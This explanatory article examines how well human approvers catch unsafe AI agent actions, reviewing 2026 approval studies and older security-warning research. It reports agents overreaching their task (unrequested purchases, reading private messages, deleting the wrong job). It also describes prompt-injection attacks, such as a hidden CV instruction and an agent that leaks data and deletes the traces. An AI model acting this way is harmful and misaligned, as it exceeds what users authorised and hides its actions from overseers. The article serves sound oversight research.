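# Validity threats in human-in-the-loop evaluations of agent safety

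## What a human-approval study measures

Human-in-the-loop evaluations of agent safety measure how well people stop harmful actions proposed by AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or buy things. Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person for permission. Researchers test this safeguard by showing participants a series of requests and counting how many of the harmful ones they reject.

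A validity threat is any feature of a human-approval study that could make its result misleading. Participants usually risk nothing of their own, know that a researcher is watching, work for an hour or less, and have never seen the project the agent is changing. People who approve an agent's actions in their own work differ on all four points, so the rate a study reports may be too high or too low for them. Working out which requires being clear about what the rate measures.

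### How a request reaches a person

At each step of a task, an agent's language model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The program can pause before carrying out the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user working in manual mode then sees an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take one action. The example in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed.

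The approver is the person who answers the prompt. If they answer Yes, the command runs. If they answer No without typing a reason, the agent stops and waits, but if they type one, the agent takes it into account and continues. The approver can also answer Yes and tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. This saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project, so similar commands then run without a prompt.

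A study of human approvers covers only the actions that reach a prompt, and many never do. Claude Code lists folders and reads files without asking. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around files and network access. In the standard setting that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes, Codex works freely in the project folder but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Those requests go to the user by default, though a setting sends them to a second AI agent instead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found that their designs vary widely. The actions a study covers therefore depend on the agent's design. If a saved rule lets an unsafe command run without a prompt, the study does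 not count it as anyone's mistake.

A developer can argue that an agent is safe because a person approves its actions. The agent will sometimes propose something harmful, through its own error or because an attacker hid instructions in a page it read, but the person sees the proposal before it takes effect and says no. How often the person actually says no has to be measured. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) objects that the field tends to assume a reviewer who is always available and reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies handing most approvals to an automated check partly with a study of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes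 changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### The four rates

An unsafe request is a proposed action that the approver should deny under a standard the researchers set before the study. The catch rate is the share of unsafe requests that approvers deny, and the miss rate is the share they do not deny. The false denial rate is the share of acceptable requests that approvers deny. The base rate is the share of all requests that are unsafe.

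Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report figures for all four in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, six of them unsafe, and gave each volunteer one of four prompt designs. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and denied 10 of 120 acceptable ones. Their catch rate was 45%, their miss rate 55% and their false denial rate 8%, at a base rate of 50%.

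A catch rate means little by itself, because an approver who denies every request catches 100% of the unacceptable ones but makes the agent useless. Deciding each request by coin toss would have given a catch rate of 50%, higher than the volunteers achieved, but would also have blocked half of the agent's legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues therefore reported approvals of acceptable requests alongside the catch rate. Anthropic did not report how often its testers denied acceptable requests.

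The same gap makes a change in catch rate hard to interpret. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses this problem in laboratory research on sustained attention, where people watch for rare targets and detect fewer of them as time passes. By analogy, a falling catch rate in an approval study could mean that people have become worse at telling unsafe requests from acceptable ones, which should increase false denials, or that they have become readier to approve everything, which should reduce them. But if participants rarely deny acceptable requests in the first place, false denials have no room to fall, and the two explanations look alike in the data.

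Laboratory studies tend to have a high base rate of unsafe requests because sessions are short and researchers want more than one such request in each. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions (39%) that each participant faced went beyond what the task required. Approvers at work presumably see a far smaller share, although they also see far more prompts.

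### Kinds of validity

Internal validity concerns whether the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better arrangement of the evidence helps approvers. They compared a prompt that combined the agent's earlier steps into one statement of the consequence with a prompt that listed the same steps in chronological order. Both prompts contained the same facts. If the first had also contained extra facts, nobody could have said whether the arrangement or the extra information made the difference.

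Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what its name suggests. A participant may click No because they spotted a danger, but also because the command is unfamiliar, or because denying has no consequences in a study and feels responsible. Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are unsafe. Turan had three simulated reviewers, language models told to act as cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded people, label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among all three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that. Where they disagree, some of the misses a study counts will be differences of opinion about risk.

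External validity is whether a result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the study. Hossain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and warn that professional reviewers who rarely encounter violations may behave differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, gives reason to take this warning seriously. It found that software practitioners based permission decisions on the task, the environment, the risk and the scope of what the agent wanted to do, and that how closely they watched the agent depended on trust, time and fatigue. A field study keeps these conditions because it observes people approving actions in their own work, accounts or projects, while a laboratory study, in which researchers set up the tasks and the environment on site or online, replaces nearly all of them.

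Critics of laboratory work often say that it lacks "ecological validity". *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the term has several incompatible meanings and advises researchers to specify the context they care about instead. One distinction from that literature is still useful. *EPELI*, a paper on a virtual-reality test of everyday behaviour, separates verisimilitude (how closely a test resembles the real situation) from veridicality (how well its results predict real performance). An approval study with a convincing terminal window and a realistic code project has verisimilitude, but it could still predict nothing about what participants do at work, while a bare list of commands on a web page might predict it rather well.

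The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue that a person perceives and the fact in the world that the cue indicates. Approval prompts are full of such cues. A forced delete command looks alarming, but developers often use it to clear out a folder of downloaded packages that they can quickly download again, and Turan put that command among the harmless but scary-looking cases. If every alarming command in a study is also unsafe, the cue is more reliable there than in ordinary work, and participants will seem more perceptive than they are. Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations, as well as people, from the setting to which the researcher wants to generalise. For approvals, that would mean drawing the requests from real logs, in roughly their real proportions.

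### One approval as a detection problem

Psychologists analyse decisions of this kind with signal detection theory. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a person who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle to work or drive. The sky is an imperfect guide to the weather, and either choice can be a mistake, so the person has to decide how grey the sky must be before they drive.

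In the model, each request raises some level of suspicion in the approver. Suspicion for acceptable requests follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suspicion for unsafe requests follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean that is higher by d′ ("d-prime"). This difference is called discriminability and measures how well the approver can tell unsafe from acceptable requests. The approver denies every request whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false denial rate. Only a larger d′ can raise the catch rate without more false denials.

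Researchers can estimate d′ by converting the catch rate and the false denial rate to z-scores and subtracting the second from the first. This gives about 1.3 for Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt and about 1.8 for the prompt that stated the consequence. Between these designs, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% and false denials rose from 8% to 14%. The better discriminability would have raised the catch rate to about 65% if the threshold had not changed, and a lower threshold accounts for the rest of the increase.

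Where should the threshold be? Let p be the base rate, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Denying is worthwhile once the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false denial. At a level of suspicion x, the unsafe curve is higher than the acceptable curve by a factor of exp(d′x − d′²/2), and denial pays when this factor is larger than

b = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false denial / cost of a miss].

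Taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

x = ln(b)/d′ + d′/2.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, present the same result but measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. The term d′/2 shifts the zero point to the mean of the acceptable requests.

Suppose one approver has d′ = 1.5, which is in the range that Hossain and colleagues' data imply, and always uses the best threshold.

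| Base rate | Cost of a miss, relative to a false denial | Best threshold | Catch rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.35 | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.75 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2.28 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |

The approver catches 77% of unsafe requests in a study where half of the requests are unsafe and both mistakes matter equally. The same approver, with the same skill and diligence, catches 22% at work, where one request in a thousand is unsafe and a miss matters 100 times as much as a false denial. Keeping the laboratory threshold at work would mean denying about 226 acceptable requests in every thousand instead of 11, which is worthwhile only if a miss matters at least about 1,000 times as much as a false denial. Turan chose the table's ratio of 50 for the worst mistakes of an automated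 guard, and presents it as a choice. Any ratio for human approvers would also be a choice, and the catch rate that counts as good behaviour depends heavily on it.

A study can also err in the other direction. Suppose half of the requests are unsafe, but the danger is imaginary and the participant wants to finish, so a false denial feels ten times as bad as a miss. Then b is 10, and the catch rate is again 22%. The same person can look careful in one study and careless in another. The effects of a high base rate and low stakes can also partly cancel out.

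In the model, the ideal approver in the fourth row of the table reads every prompt and still approves almost 99%. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and suggests that many are clicking through by reflex. They may well be, but the model casts some doubt on this common reading of field data, because users who read every prompt could have an equally high approval rate.

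### Where the model falls short

People adjust their thresholds less than they should, which Locke and Robinson call conservatism and describe as common among healthy observers. In a tone-discrimination experiment they reanalysed, the reward for correctly naming one tone was four times the reward for the other, which put the best threshold 0.4 units from neutral. Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood moved theirs by 0.13 on average, about a third of the way. If approvers at work moved in the same proportion (there is no evidence on this either way), the person in the fourth row would catch about 60% of unsafe requests instead of 22%, and would deny 11% of acceptable ones. The drop between laboratory and work might then be much smaller than the ideal model implies.

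Approvers also have to rely on their own estimates of the base rate and of how serious each kind of error is. With the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved more than was ideal for an even split with equally serious errors. Their threshold would have suited a base rate of about 28%. They may have applied expectations from ordinary life, or a false denial may have bothered them more than a miss.

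The more serious limitation is that the model assumes the approver reads each prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who presses Yes without reading forms no level of suspicion to compare with a threshold, so no threshold can describe their behaviour. The model needs a separate measure of attention, the share of prompts that the approver reads.

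Leaving out the false-denial rate can lead to the wrong diagnosis, because approvers with nearly the same catch rate can need different remedies. The approver with the threshold of 2.28 catches 22% of unsafe requests and denies about 1% of acceptable ones. Another approver with the same discriminability uses the laboratory threshold of 0.75 but reads only 28% of prompts and approves the rest unread. This approver also catches 22% of unsafe requests but denies 6% of acceptable ones. A third reads every prompt and uses the 0.75 threshold but cannot tell unsafe requests from acceptable ones, and so denies about 23% of each.

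The false denial rate separates these cases only if the researcher already knows how much the approver reads. The usual formula gives the inattentive approver a d′ of about 0.7, half the true value, which would lead the researcher to conclude that the person needed better information. The researcher can avoid this error by varying how blatant the unsafe requests are. A careful approver with a high threshold will still stop the blatant ones, while an approver who is not reading will miss them as often as the subtle ones. Research on sustained attention uses this technique. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults on a visual task and found that over time they set stricter thresholds for reporting a target, discriminated less well and had more lapses of attention. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a later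 analysis of the same general type, found changes in thresholds and lapses but no loss of discriminability. Judging small shapes on a screen is very different from reading shell commands, but these studies support treating attention as a separate quantity.

### What each difference acts on

Low personal stakes affect the threshold, because a miss that harms nobody matters little to the participant, and attention, because reading takes effort. Pay also affects both, but the direction depends on the terms. A flat fee rewards speed, whereas with a bonus for correct answers, each kind of mistake means missing out on money. Knowing about the study should increase attention. If participants also guess that the researcher is looking for denials, they may lower their thresholds to oblige. This is a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by what participants think the researcher wants.

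A high base rate lowers the threshold of anyone who notices it. Short sessions mainly affect attention, because they end before participants have had much time to habituate, or respond less to a prompt they see repeatedly. Unfamiliarity with the project affects discriminability. A project's owner knows whether the folder an agent is about to delete holds temporary files or the only copy of last year's accounts, while a participant who has never seen the project has to guess from the folder's name.

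## What recent studies of agent approval found

Four studies from 2026 measured how often people denied unsafe requests from an AI agent, and the rates ranged from 14% to 76%. In a fifth study, few people reported noticing anything wrong while an attacker was steering their agent. People missed a lot in all five studies, but the designs differ so much that the variation in results is hard to interpret.

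### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest catch rate comes from a coding study by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment that contained none of their own code. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. This kind of prompt is called a planted request, a harmless imitation of an unsafe request that researchers insert to see whether the approver denies it.

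Of the 1,053 testers, 143 denied the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 12% to 16%. Each tester saw only one planted request, so an earlier one could not have put them on guard. Anthropic's automatic check, run on the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check let through, so both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. Testers therefore caught about 5% of the commands the check missed and 15% of those it blocked. In this experiment, having a person review whatever the check let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. There is no sign that people and the check had complementary strengths, though six cases are few.

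Anthropic cited this result, along with simulated attacks and an analysis of real sessions, to support changing Claude Code's default permission mode. On August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in auto mode, in which the check replaces most approval prompts. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor.

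Anthropic disclosed that the testers were not working on real projects and knew about the evaluation. It did not report how much they earned, how long they worked, what instructions they had or which commands they saw. Their background is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart caption. Someone who writes shell commands every day could read the same prompt very differently from someone who tests finished apps.

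The missing false denial rate matters most. If the testers denied 1% of acceptable requests, their discriminability under the signal detection formula would be about 1.2, close to the 1.3 of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a conventional prompt, and their low catch rate would reflect a high threshold for denying requests. If they denied 10%, their discriminability would be about 0.2, and they would hardly be able to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones. Both figures assume that the testers read every prompt, which is doubtful because the catch rate fell as sessions went on. Anthropic must have had the data to calculate this rate, because every session also contained ordinary prompts.

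The August comparison also lacks a false denial rate for the check. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Neither figure carries over to the tester study, which involved different actions. Anthropic also wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". Most of the August testers were evidently not reviewing that carefully. The study could not test whether people do so when the project is their own.

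### Studies with many unsafe requests

People caught far more of the unsafe requests in three studies that showed each person several within minutes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes. They followed an AI assistant through a simulated day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrapped up the travel plans. The instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant and said there were no right or wrong answers. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, and the other 11 were necessary for its assigned task.

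Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false denial rate of 5.9%. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Yan gave the remaining participants fewer prompts. For 44 of them, a language model allowed eight of the necessary actions by itself and referred the other ten actions to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Another 35 first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. Most of their rules (114 of 140) required the assistant to ask first, but when it asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching requests. The actions and the pay were the same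 in all three groups, so the way a system asks for permission can apparently have a large effect on how much overreach people block.

Hossain and colleagues varied the approval prompt. Their volunteers were unpaid and spent about 20 minutes on the study, including two practice requests. Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action. They approved 43.3% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the prompt reorganized the same facts around the action's consequence.

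Most of the improvement came from the added information. The final rearrangement accounts for about eight points, with an uncertainty range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. More information also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the consequence statement.

Many of the misses behind the 55.0% reflect what the short prompt left out. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, the danger lay in how the action related to earlier steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows. The short prompt showed neither the restriction nor the steps that produced the file, so a volunteer who read it carefully would still have had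 no good reason to refuse.

The largest data set comes from a browser game in which the player has 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, about 34% of which are threats. After a mistake, the player loses points and the game freezes for a few seconds. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player missed one threat in three.

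Players missed some kinds of threat much more often than others. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35.0% of commands that reached outside the project, such as one that reads a file of cloud passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs the script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They may not have read the log, or may not have understood it in the few seconds they had.

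Wauters gives no overall false denial rate, but some results suggest it was high. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out build files 45% of the time. However, 7% of players approved every command.

With so many decisions, sampling error is negligible, but players chose to take part, many of them presumably because a technology forum had discussed the game. One person could also play repeatedly. The scoring affected how people played, and the game's author, writing under a forum name, changed the rules after a player found that denying everything at top speed earned a badge for security (Wirbelwind, 2026, *Continue?*). Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* mentions that a few people skipped the game and fabricated their scores, some claiming to have reviewed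 465 commands in a minute.

### Noticing an attack without a prompt

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a much bleaker figure in *Are You Sure?*, but it measures something else. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and paid them €9 an hour for sessions of about 40 minutes. Each person completed three tasks with the help of an AI agent on the HAT-Lab platform. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate, and a hidden instruction in one CV made the agent overrate that applicant. In another, a doctored tool description made the agent add $10 to one ride company's fares. Every task contained an attack, which the researchers revealed only afterwards.

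Li and colleagues asked participants in a questionnaire whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. Participants had no request to approve or deny. With the weakest warning, a disclaimer at the start of the session, 8.6% noticed something and only 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly. The share who noticed something was 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's answers and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious.

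The 8.6% figure is not a catch rate, because people may approve an action despite noticing something odd, or deny one out of caution without noticing anything. Some of the attacks also left little to notice. In the email task, the agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. An approval prompt would have shown that reply before it was sent, so approvers might well have caught more.

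The 8.6% figure could also be too high, because without attack-free tasks we can't know how many participants would have reported something unusual anyway. If 5% answer "Yes" or "Unsure" after a normal task, more than half of that 8.6% would be noise.

Li and colleagues also report some figures inconsistently. They describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. They present 8.6% as a share of participants, yet they also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, and that overall rate is higher than the rate for any of the three warnings. The lower percentages may be shares of tasks, since each person did three. The ranking of the warnings is plausible, but the exact rates are less certain.

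### Comparing the five studies

The table lists the features that could affect each result. For Yan's study, both rates come from the group that decided on every action.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues | Wauters | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 testers from a research vendor | 113 people outside the software industry, 34 of them deciding on every action | 80 volunteers from social media, 20 per prompt design | Anonymous players, over 40,000 plays | 303 people from Prolific |
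| Pay | Paid, amount undisclosed | $10 | None | None | €9 an hour |
| What they were told | That they were under evaluation, but not for what | That the study was about working with an AI assistant | To review an agent's proposed actions | To spot dangerous commands against the clock | To complete tasks with an agent's help |
| Base rate | One planted request per session, share undisclosed | 39% | 50% | About 34% | An attack in every task |
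| Session length | Undisclosed, over 50 prompts for some | About 11 minutes | About 20 minutes | 60 seconds | About 40 minutes |
| What was at risk | Nothing of their own | Nothing of their own | Nothing of their own | Points in a game | Nothing of their own |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the prompt | About 66% | Not measured (8.6% to 25.0% noticed something) |
| False denial rate | Undisclosed | 5.9% | 8.3% to 14.2% | No overall figure (45% for one routine command) | Not measured |

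The starkest contrast in the table is between Anthropic's testers, who missed a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, and the game's players, who missed obviously destructive ones 12% of the time. Players expected threats, met one every few commands and lost points for mistakes. Testers had coding work to do and no particular reason to expect a trap. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, as could the choice of commands, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. Players also had only about six seconds per command, which should have made them miss more.

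The order of these three studies' catch rates is not reliable evidence about the effects of pay, base rates or who took part. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw the highest proportion of unsafe requests, at half, but with the conventional prompt they caught only 45% of them, a lower rate than Yan's participants or the game's players achieved. This doesn't show that base rates are unimportant, because the volunteers also had harder requests and less information. Changing the prompt alone raised their catch rate to 76%, and the rates from Yan's study and the game both fall between 45% and 76%.

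Yan's 34 participants and the volunteers who saw the consequence statement seem to have told good requests from bad about equally well. The signal detection formula, which takes false denials into account, gives a discriminability of about 1.8 for both groups. The volunteers had a higher catch rate (76%, against 60% for Yan's participants), but on this reading they were only readier to deny requests. Catch rates alone would have suggested that they were better judges. The discriminability estimates are rough because they pool results across people and across requests of differing difficulty.

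Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt, Yan varied the permission system, and Li and colleagues varied the warning. None of the five studies varied what participants stood to lose, how much they earned, whether they knew they were being evaluated, or how common unsafe requests were.

### Who decides what is unsafe

All these rates also depend on which requests the researchers labelled unsafe. Yan labelled an action unsafe if the assigned task did not call for it. One of the seven overreaching actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action (88%) approved it. Approval of the other six ranged from 21% to 35%. Nobody had asked for the call, but many real travellers would be glad of it. Excluding the call raises the group's catch rate from about 60% to 68%.

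Yan recognises the problem and distinguishes what a task authorises from what a person wants. A person can object to an action the task authorises or want one it doesn't. For example, booking the $35 ride to the airport was part of the task, but a participant might reasonably want the assistant to ask before spending the money.

Still, personal preference does not explain all the approvals. Before the simulated day began, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should never take on its own. Those who then wrote standing rules received 56 overreaching requests for kinds of action they had marked "never", and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and Yan's data cannot show why they approved. But treating every approval as a matter of preference would ignore the conflict with what these participants had said earlier.

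Anthropic's automatic check applies a narrower standard. It first checks an action against more than twenty rules about dangers such as irreversible deletion or sending private data outside the company, then assesses whether the user authorised the action. A call to confirm a flight would probably break none of those rules, so it could count as a miss in Yan's study but be acceptable under Anthropic's policy.

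The game's labels drew objections. The most divisive command displays a settings file called .zshrc, and 45.9% of players approved it. Wauters counted it as a threat because many developers keep passwords for online services in that file. Other developers keep nothing secret there, and one wrote in the forum thread that theirs was already public. The owner of a real computer would know whether the file held secrets, but the game had no file, so players could only guess what the author had in mind.

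Another dispute was over a command that made the project download its software packages from a company's internal server. The game labeled it safe. A player argued that an instruction to switch package sources should be a red flag, and in May Wirbelwind agreed to move the command to the threats. Yet the statistics from August still list it among the benign commands that players blocked too often, at 59%. If it were labeled a threat, the same decisions would count as a 59% catch rate.

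Violations of a written restriction are harder to dispute. Hossain and colleagues could point to an instruction such as "summary totals only" and show that the file broke it. But real instructions are often much vaguer. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The automatic check also has trouble with such cases. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions missed by the check, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

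Disagreement over labels matters less when researchers publish their requests and the result for each one. Yan did, so anyone can recalculate the catch rate without the airport call. Anthropic describes its planted commands only as "clearly dangerous". A 13.6% catch rate is alarming if they all resembled wiping a home folder, but if some were more like clearing out build files, part of the 86% who approved may have made a defensible choice.

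## Low personal stakes and artificial pay

A developer who lets an agent delete the wrong folder has to rebuild it, while a lab participant who approves the same command just moves on to the next prompt. None of the 2026 agent studies varied what participants stood to lose, so the best evidence on how much this matters comes from older computer security research, in which people also had to decide whether to proceed despite a warning. Payment can also make participants more or less careful, depending on what it rewards.

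### How stakes enter an approval

Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to delete a folder of last month's customer reports. How much the developer could lose by approving depends partly on who needs the reports. A developer who runs a one-person business bears the whole loss, while one who works for a large company may bear very little of it. The loss also depends on whether anyone can restore the folder. If there is a backup from last night, restoring it takes about twenty minutes. Other harms, such as a leaked password, can't be undone.

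Mistakes also differ in how soon their consequences appear. The developer may notice the missing folder within a minute, but a thief may wait months before using a stolen password, and by then nobody will connect the theft with one click. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) cites psychological research linking learning from a mistake to how soon its consequences follow.

Refusing also creates work for the developer, who then has to figure out what the agent was trying to do and perhaps do the job by hand. A two-minute delay hardly matters on a quiet afternoon but might matter an hour before a release.

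When the files, accounts and deadlines belong to the researcher, participants lose nothing if the agent causes damage, so it makes no difference to them how soon the damage appears or whether anyone can repair it. Refusing an action also has no consequence for them unless it makes the session longer. The best threshold for approval depends on how harmful a wrong approval is relative to a wrong refusal, and here both do almost no harm. Small motives, such as wanting to finish or to look competent, then drive decisions, which makes the direction of the bias hard to predict. Participants may deny freely because nobody is waiting for the work, or approve everything because nobody will suffer.

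The effect on attention is easier to predict: people with nothing to protect should read less.

### Role players and account holders

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people take more care when the risk is their own. They recruited 67 customers of one bank with flyers around Harvard University and paid each $25 to complete five online banking tasks, alone in a classroom. Nineteen played a doctor and used a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that he worried about his password falling into the wrong hands. The other 28 logged in to their own accounts.

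During the last three logins, a program on the laptop made the connection look increasingly suspicious. At the first, it removed the "https" and the lock symbol that indicate an encrypted connection. At the second, a maintenance notice also replaced the personal picture that the bank told customers to look for before typing their password. At the third, the program showed a full-page browser warning that recommended closing the site. Typing the password anyway corresponds to approving an unsafe request, and withholding it corresponds to denying one.

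| Warning sign | Role players who withheld the password | Role players with the security instruction | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 27 |
| Personal picture missing | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 18 (44%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

The totals shrink because Schechter and colleagues dropped people whose responses they could not verify. At the full-page warning, 37% of all role players withheld the password, compared with 64% of those using their own accounts. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 50 percentage points. Schechter and colleagues also compared how early in the three logins each person first refused, and the role players behaved significantly less securely on that measure (p = 0.037).

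That result depends heavily on the role players who received the security instruction. The cleanest comparison is between the other two groups, neither of which was told anything about security. Their figures were 64% and 44%, and the difference in their security scores was not significant (p = 0.18). Oddly, the role players whose character worried about his password were the least careful of all. This may be chance, or, as Schechter and colleagues suggest, the longer instructions may have made participants feel more strongly that they were playing a part.

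Three of the unverified responses to the full-page warning came from people using their own accounts who reported typing their passwords, though the program had no record of it. The own-account group's rate falls to 56% if they did type them and rises to 68% if they did not, but both figures are well above the role players' 37%.

Participants using real accounts behaved almost the same as the others until a warning filled the screen. Nobody reacted to the missing lock icon, including the 27 people whose own money was apparently at risk. A personal stake can make people act on a suspicion, but they have to become suspicious first. The warnings came in a fixed order, so they can't be strictly compared, because two odd logins may have put people on guard for the last one. Still, the results suggest that low stakes distort catch rates more for blatantly harmful commands than for subtle ones.

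Asking participants to imagine a stake does not seem to be enough to make them act as if they had one. Schechter and colleagues describe an earlier browser study by Whalen and Inkpen, who gave participants credit card details and asked them to treat the data as their own. Many did not check whether a page was secure, because the data were not theirs.

### Trust in the researchers

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, objected that even the people using their own accounts were behaving as research participants. They had volunteered to help improve online banking, and researchers gave them banking tasks in a university building. Refusing to log in meant failing the task and letting the researchers down. Patrick also noted that the study had lost some of the people most worried about privacy, including three who refused to sign the consent form. He concluded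 that the study overestimated how often people ignore such warnings in real life.

He also pointed out that nobody had checked whether participants felt at risk. A colleague of one of the study's authors replied in the comments that people's failure to recognise the danger was what the study measured. Both have a point. Someone who does not understand a browser warning in the study will not understand it at home either, but someone who understands it and goes ahead because they assume Harvard would not let anyone rob them might well stop at home. The two look identical in the data, and the second person's assumption was correct, because the connection to the bank was secure throughout.

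A general willingness to cooperate cannot explain why people with their own accounts refused more often, because everyone sat in the same classrooms and received the same fee from the same researchers. Trust may even have reduced the difference between the groups, since it reassured the only group with something to lose.

Dropouts may have narrowed the gap further. Five people could not take part because they had forgotten their passwords or the answers to their security questions. The role players had a sheet with this information, so these losses presumably fell on the own-account group. Patrick suspected that some of the five were making an excuse, but also noted that people often forget passwords. If all five would have heeded the warning, the own-account group's rate would have been 70%.

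The objection weakens the absolute figures more. Of the account holders, 36% typed their password despite the full-page warning, but this is a poor estimate of how often bank customers would do so at home, and it could be too high or too low. Schechter and colleagues note that a customer at home may have a bill to pay, which is a much better reason to log in than telling a researcher whether the number of pennies in the account is odd or even.

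There is also some direct evidence that people feel safe in laboratories. When another team repeated a 2008 laboratory study of browser warnings, participants acted very differently from how they said they would in everyday life. The participants attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered. This supports Patrick's explanation but is little help in estimating the size of the effect, because people like to think of themselves as careful and the study gave them a convenient excuse for having clicked through a warning.

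### What the payment rewards

For a participant who cares only about money, the best threshold for denying requests depends on how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one, for unsafe and for acceptable requests. A 10-cent reward for denying an unsafe request therefore has the same effect on that threshold as a 10-cent fine for approving it. Real people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so the fine would probably make them stricter than the reward would.

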